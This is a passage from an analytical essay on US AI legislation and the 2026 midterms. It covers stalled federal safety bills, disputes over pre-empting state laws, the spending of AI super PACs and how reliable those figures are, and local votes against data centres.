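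Trump's posts came in the middle of that week, and they can't have helped. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to his opposition. But Cruz blamed disagreement between the parties, and Democrats would have found a bill that overrode state laws difficult to support even if Trump had said nothing. Members also had very little time, since they wanted to go home and campaign.

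The table shows where the main proposals stood by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports; let the government suspend dangerous models | Trahan was rewriting it, so far without Obernolte's agreement |
| Senate AI safety bill | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Create a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |
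| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Make developers submit models for government testing | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Not passed |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Capito (R) and others | Change how the government issues permits; protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres | Senate voted 73–25 on 9 November to take it forward |
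| Limits on chip exports | Members of both parties | Restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China | Supporters hoped to add them to the defence bill |

Of the two proposals that had made the most progress, one is about electricity and permits and the other is about export limits, which both Johnson and Jeffries wanted, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither is mainly about making AI models safe. Republicans and Democrats evidently can act together on AI when the subject is China or household bills, but that doesn't mean they would do the same for safety tests.

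Brad Carson of Public First Action had suggested two compromises that might win over both parties. One concerned how easily the government could shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, while the Senate negotiators were thought to favour making the government go to court. Londono objects to broad shutdown powers because a president could use them against a company whose models produce opinions the president dislikes. Londono wants a clear threshold and a hearing before a judge, though this might slow the response to an emergency.

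Requiring a court order looks like the better way to hold a coalition together, because Democrats don't want to give this power to Trump and Republicans wouldn't want to give it to his successor if a Democrat wins in 2028. Getting an order takes time, which matters most if an AI system is already attacking computers. A bill could let officials suspend a model for a few days and require a judge to approve anything longer.

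Carson's other compromise was over whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. The FRONTIER Act mostly takes the narrow approach but leaves states free to protect minors. That may satisfy parents' groups, since they lose nothing, but it gives them little reason to campaign for the bill.

The biggest change after the elections was on pre-emption. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal law would set minimum requirements and stricter state laws would remain in force. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

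Trahan needs him less than before because, after their victory, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without any Republicans. Enacting one is hardly easier, though, because it would still have to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and then a possible veto by Trump.

Some cross-party work continued. In November House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and one Republican. It has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and respond to AI incidents. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He opposed a separate AI committee because it would take the subject away from his own, and some incoming Democratic committee chairs disliked the idea for the same reason. Disputes over which committee controls a bill can delay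 it even when nobody opposes the bill itself.

The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* suggests that blurred party lines have slowed legislation, which is a problem for people who want to avoid partisan division. When an issue is identified with one party, that party's leaders can choose a bill and push their members to support it, but on AI each camp has had its own bill. Still, a Democratic majority with a single bill would face the same veto.

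### How the super PACs cover both parties

Leading the Future, the industry's network, supports Democrats through its arm Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. Public First, its pro-regulation rival, supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values.

This lets a network help a conservative in a Republican primary under a different name from the one on its adverts for a progressive. It also means the networks can take the opposite side from the one voters might expect. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won, while Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer.

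The two networks competed mostly in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analysed election filings up to late October. As summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

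More than two fifths of the primary money, $21.3 million, went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. By the networks' rounded totals, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future thus defeated Bores without electing a supporter of its policies. It probably also hoped to frighten other politicians. But the campaign led OpenAI employees to protest, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores said that the money had drawn attention to AI.

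### Do the election figures hold up?

Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. The figure comes from a tracker that Transformer compiled from Federal Election Commission filings, and it covers reports up to 6 November. Other counts are higher, as the table shows, including the one in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

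| Count | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, in Gage | $72.3 million | Spending for or against candidates that groups had reported by 6 November |
| White's tracker, in Stan | $79 million | 68 House and Senate seats |
| NDTV Profit | At least $117 million | Over $63 million by Public First's own count and at least $54 million by Leading the Future |

The gap of more than $40 million probably comes mostly from different definitions. Federal candidate filings leave out state races, for example, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Groups can also pay for adverts and organising that don't count as support for a candidate. Further reports were due in December. So $72.3 million is a fair minimum for direct spending on federal candidates, but it underestimates the networks' total spending.

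Even the higher figure is small compared with other political spending from the technology sector. NDTV Profit reports that Musk alone put more than $445 million into the elections and that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) found that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investors behind much of Leading the Future's money, gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Voters therefore have some reason to see the AI industry as Republican, although its best-known super PAC supports both parties.

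Gage also says that two groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, defeated all 11 candidates they targeted. Both belong to the faction she calls AI Populists. They targeted only ten different people, because both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted. Other reports confirm at least seven of the ten defeats: Husted, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan, Tom Barrett, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout and Jimmy Gomez. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

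A perfect record is less impressive in such a year. If each candidate had an 80% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). The real chance would have been higher, because a national swing moves many races at once. The groups targeted Republicans in only seven House races, so most of the seats that changed hands did so without the groups' involvement. Gage herself warns that it is difficult to separate the effect of the money from that of the wave.

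Gomez's defeat is the exception, because a swing towards the Democrats can't explain why a Democratic incumbent in Los Angeles lost. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and Flint, and another $300,000 supporting his opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That much money could matter in a single House district, though nobody has shown that it decided the race.

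Her third figure is that 40 of 41 local measures on data centres went against the industry. Stan gives the same numbers, but both may have taken them from the same count. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts over 40 measures. The exact total is uncertain, but the industry clearly lost nearly all the votes. The measures were in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio, and the only one the industry won was in Harwood, North Dakota.

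These votes are strong evidence about local opposition to data centres, but weaker evidence about views on AI. The places that voted aren't typical, because residents mostly get to vote on a project only after it has annoyed enough of them to collect signatures or press the council. Someone who opposes a data centre because of noise and higher electricity bills may also have no opinion about testing AI models.

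### What the exit poll shows

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres helped the Democrats.

The 56% is better evidence that politicians will pay attention to AI than that AI changed who won. It doesn't mean that AI decided more than half of all votes, because people can call many issues a major factor in the same election, and a loyal Democrat may say this about AI but would have voted Democratic anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the figure may reflect concern about electricity bills more than concern about cyberattacks by AI agents.

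### How much the coalitions and their money caused

Several groups had records that look like evidence of influence until one considers how they chose their races.

| Group | Record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won seats in Congress | Many were in safe seats |
| Public First | 10 of 17 won | Its Democrats won in a Democratic year, while most of its Republicans lost |
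| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | All ten of the candidates they opposed lost | Nine were Republicans |

Leading the Future did badly in competitive general-election races. Groups linked to it spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, trying to save the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Flint in Montana and Buckhout in North Carolina also lost. The nickname may have hurt Graham, but other Republicans lost in unlikely places that night, and she might have lost by more without the adverts.

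Public First's results are disappointing for people who want Republican champions of AI safety. The Democrats it backed included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote or promoted state AI laws. Four of the Republicans it backed lost, including Singer, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was a rare success. The new Congress will therefore have more experienced advocates of AI rules among Democrats but few new ones among Republicans. Republicans backed by the industry also lost close races, so these defeats don't show that Republican voters rejected the message.

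The money also seems to have bought limited loyalty, since candidates can evidently accept an interest group's adverts and then side with their voters. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats who gained most from Leading the Future's money, called for federal guardrails after he won. Byron Donalds, whom the group helped to become governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

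Other events explain much of what happened in September better than the coalition does. The Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown all came before the Assembly, and so did the Senate negotiations. Many of the Assembly's speakers had held the same views for years. The speakers may have made the alarm look bipartisan, which kept Republicans who shared it from looking like Democrats, but there is no way to tell how much that mattered.

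The strongest evidence of the coalition's influence is still the defeat of the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. The defeat didn't follow a spectacular AI incident or a backlash against the industry's main super PAC, which didn't yet exist. Public opinion helped, but polls alone wouldn't have led Blackburn to abandon her deal with Cruz within a day.

### Why blocking was easier than passing

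By December 2026 cross-party opposition had kept pre-emption out of both the budget bill and the defence bill, but no comprehensive federal law on AI safety had passed. This pattern is common to most subjects in American law-making, because a bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, and opponents can block it at any of those stages.

The ban's opponents needed only four Republican votes in the Senate, whereas a law on testing AI models would have needed 13, even with Trump's support. The four also had an easier task, because they could vote to keep existing laws without agreeing on what a good law would contain. A parent who wants rules on chatbots and a governor who wants no federal interference can both oppose a ban, but they would disagree about creating a federal regulator.

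The same advantage now helps the opponents of regulation. NDTV Profit notes that Leading the Future can use its access to lawmakers to stop or weaken a bill even though it lost its biggest races. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and told supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. Hunt has an interest in a bill that his funders would accept, but he is right about the 60 votes.

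Opponents can get much of what they want by weakening a bill instead of killing it. Hindustan Times reports that California's and New York's AI safety laws would have had larger penalties and exposed companies to more liability without pressure from groups such as Leading the Future. Democrats in both states could pass the laws without Republican votes, but their majorities didn't prevent these changes.

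Advocates' next chance to pass legislation may nevertheless be in the states. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill in 2027. Congress hasn't overridden the states, so those governments and Fiefia can go ahead, although the White House could oppose him again.
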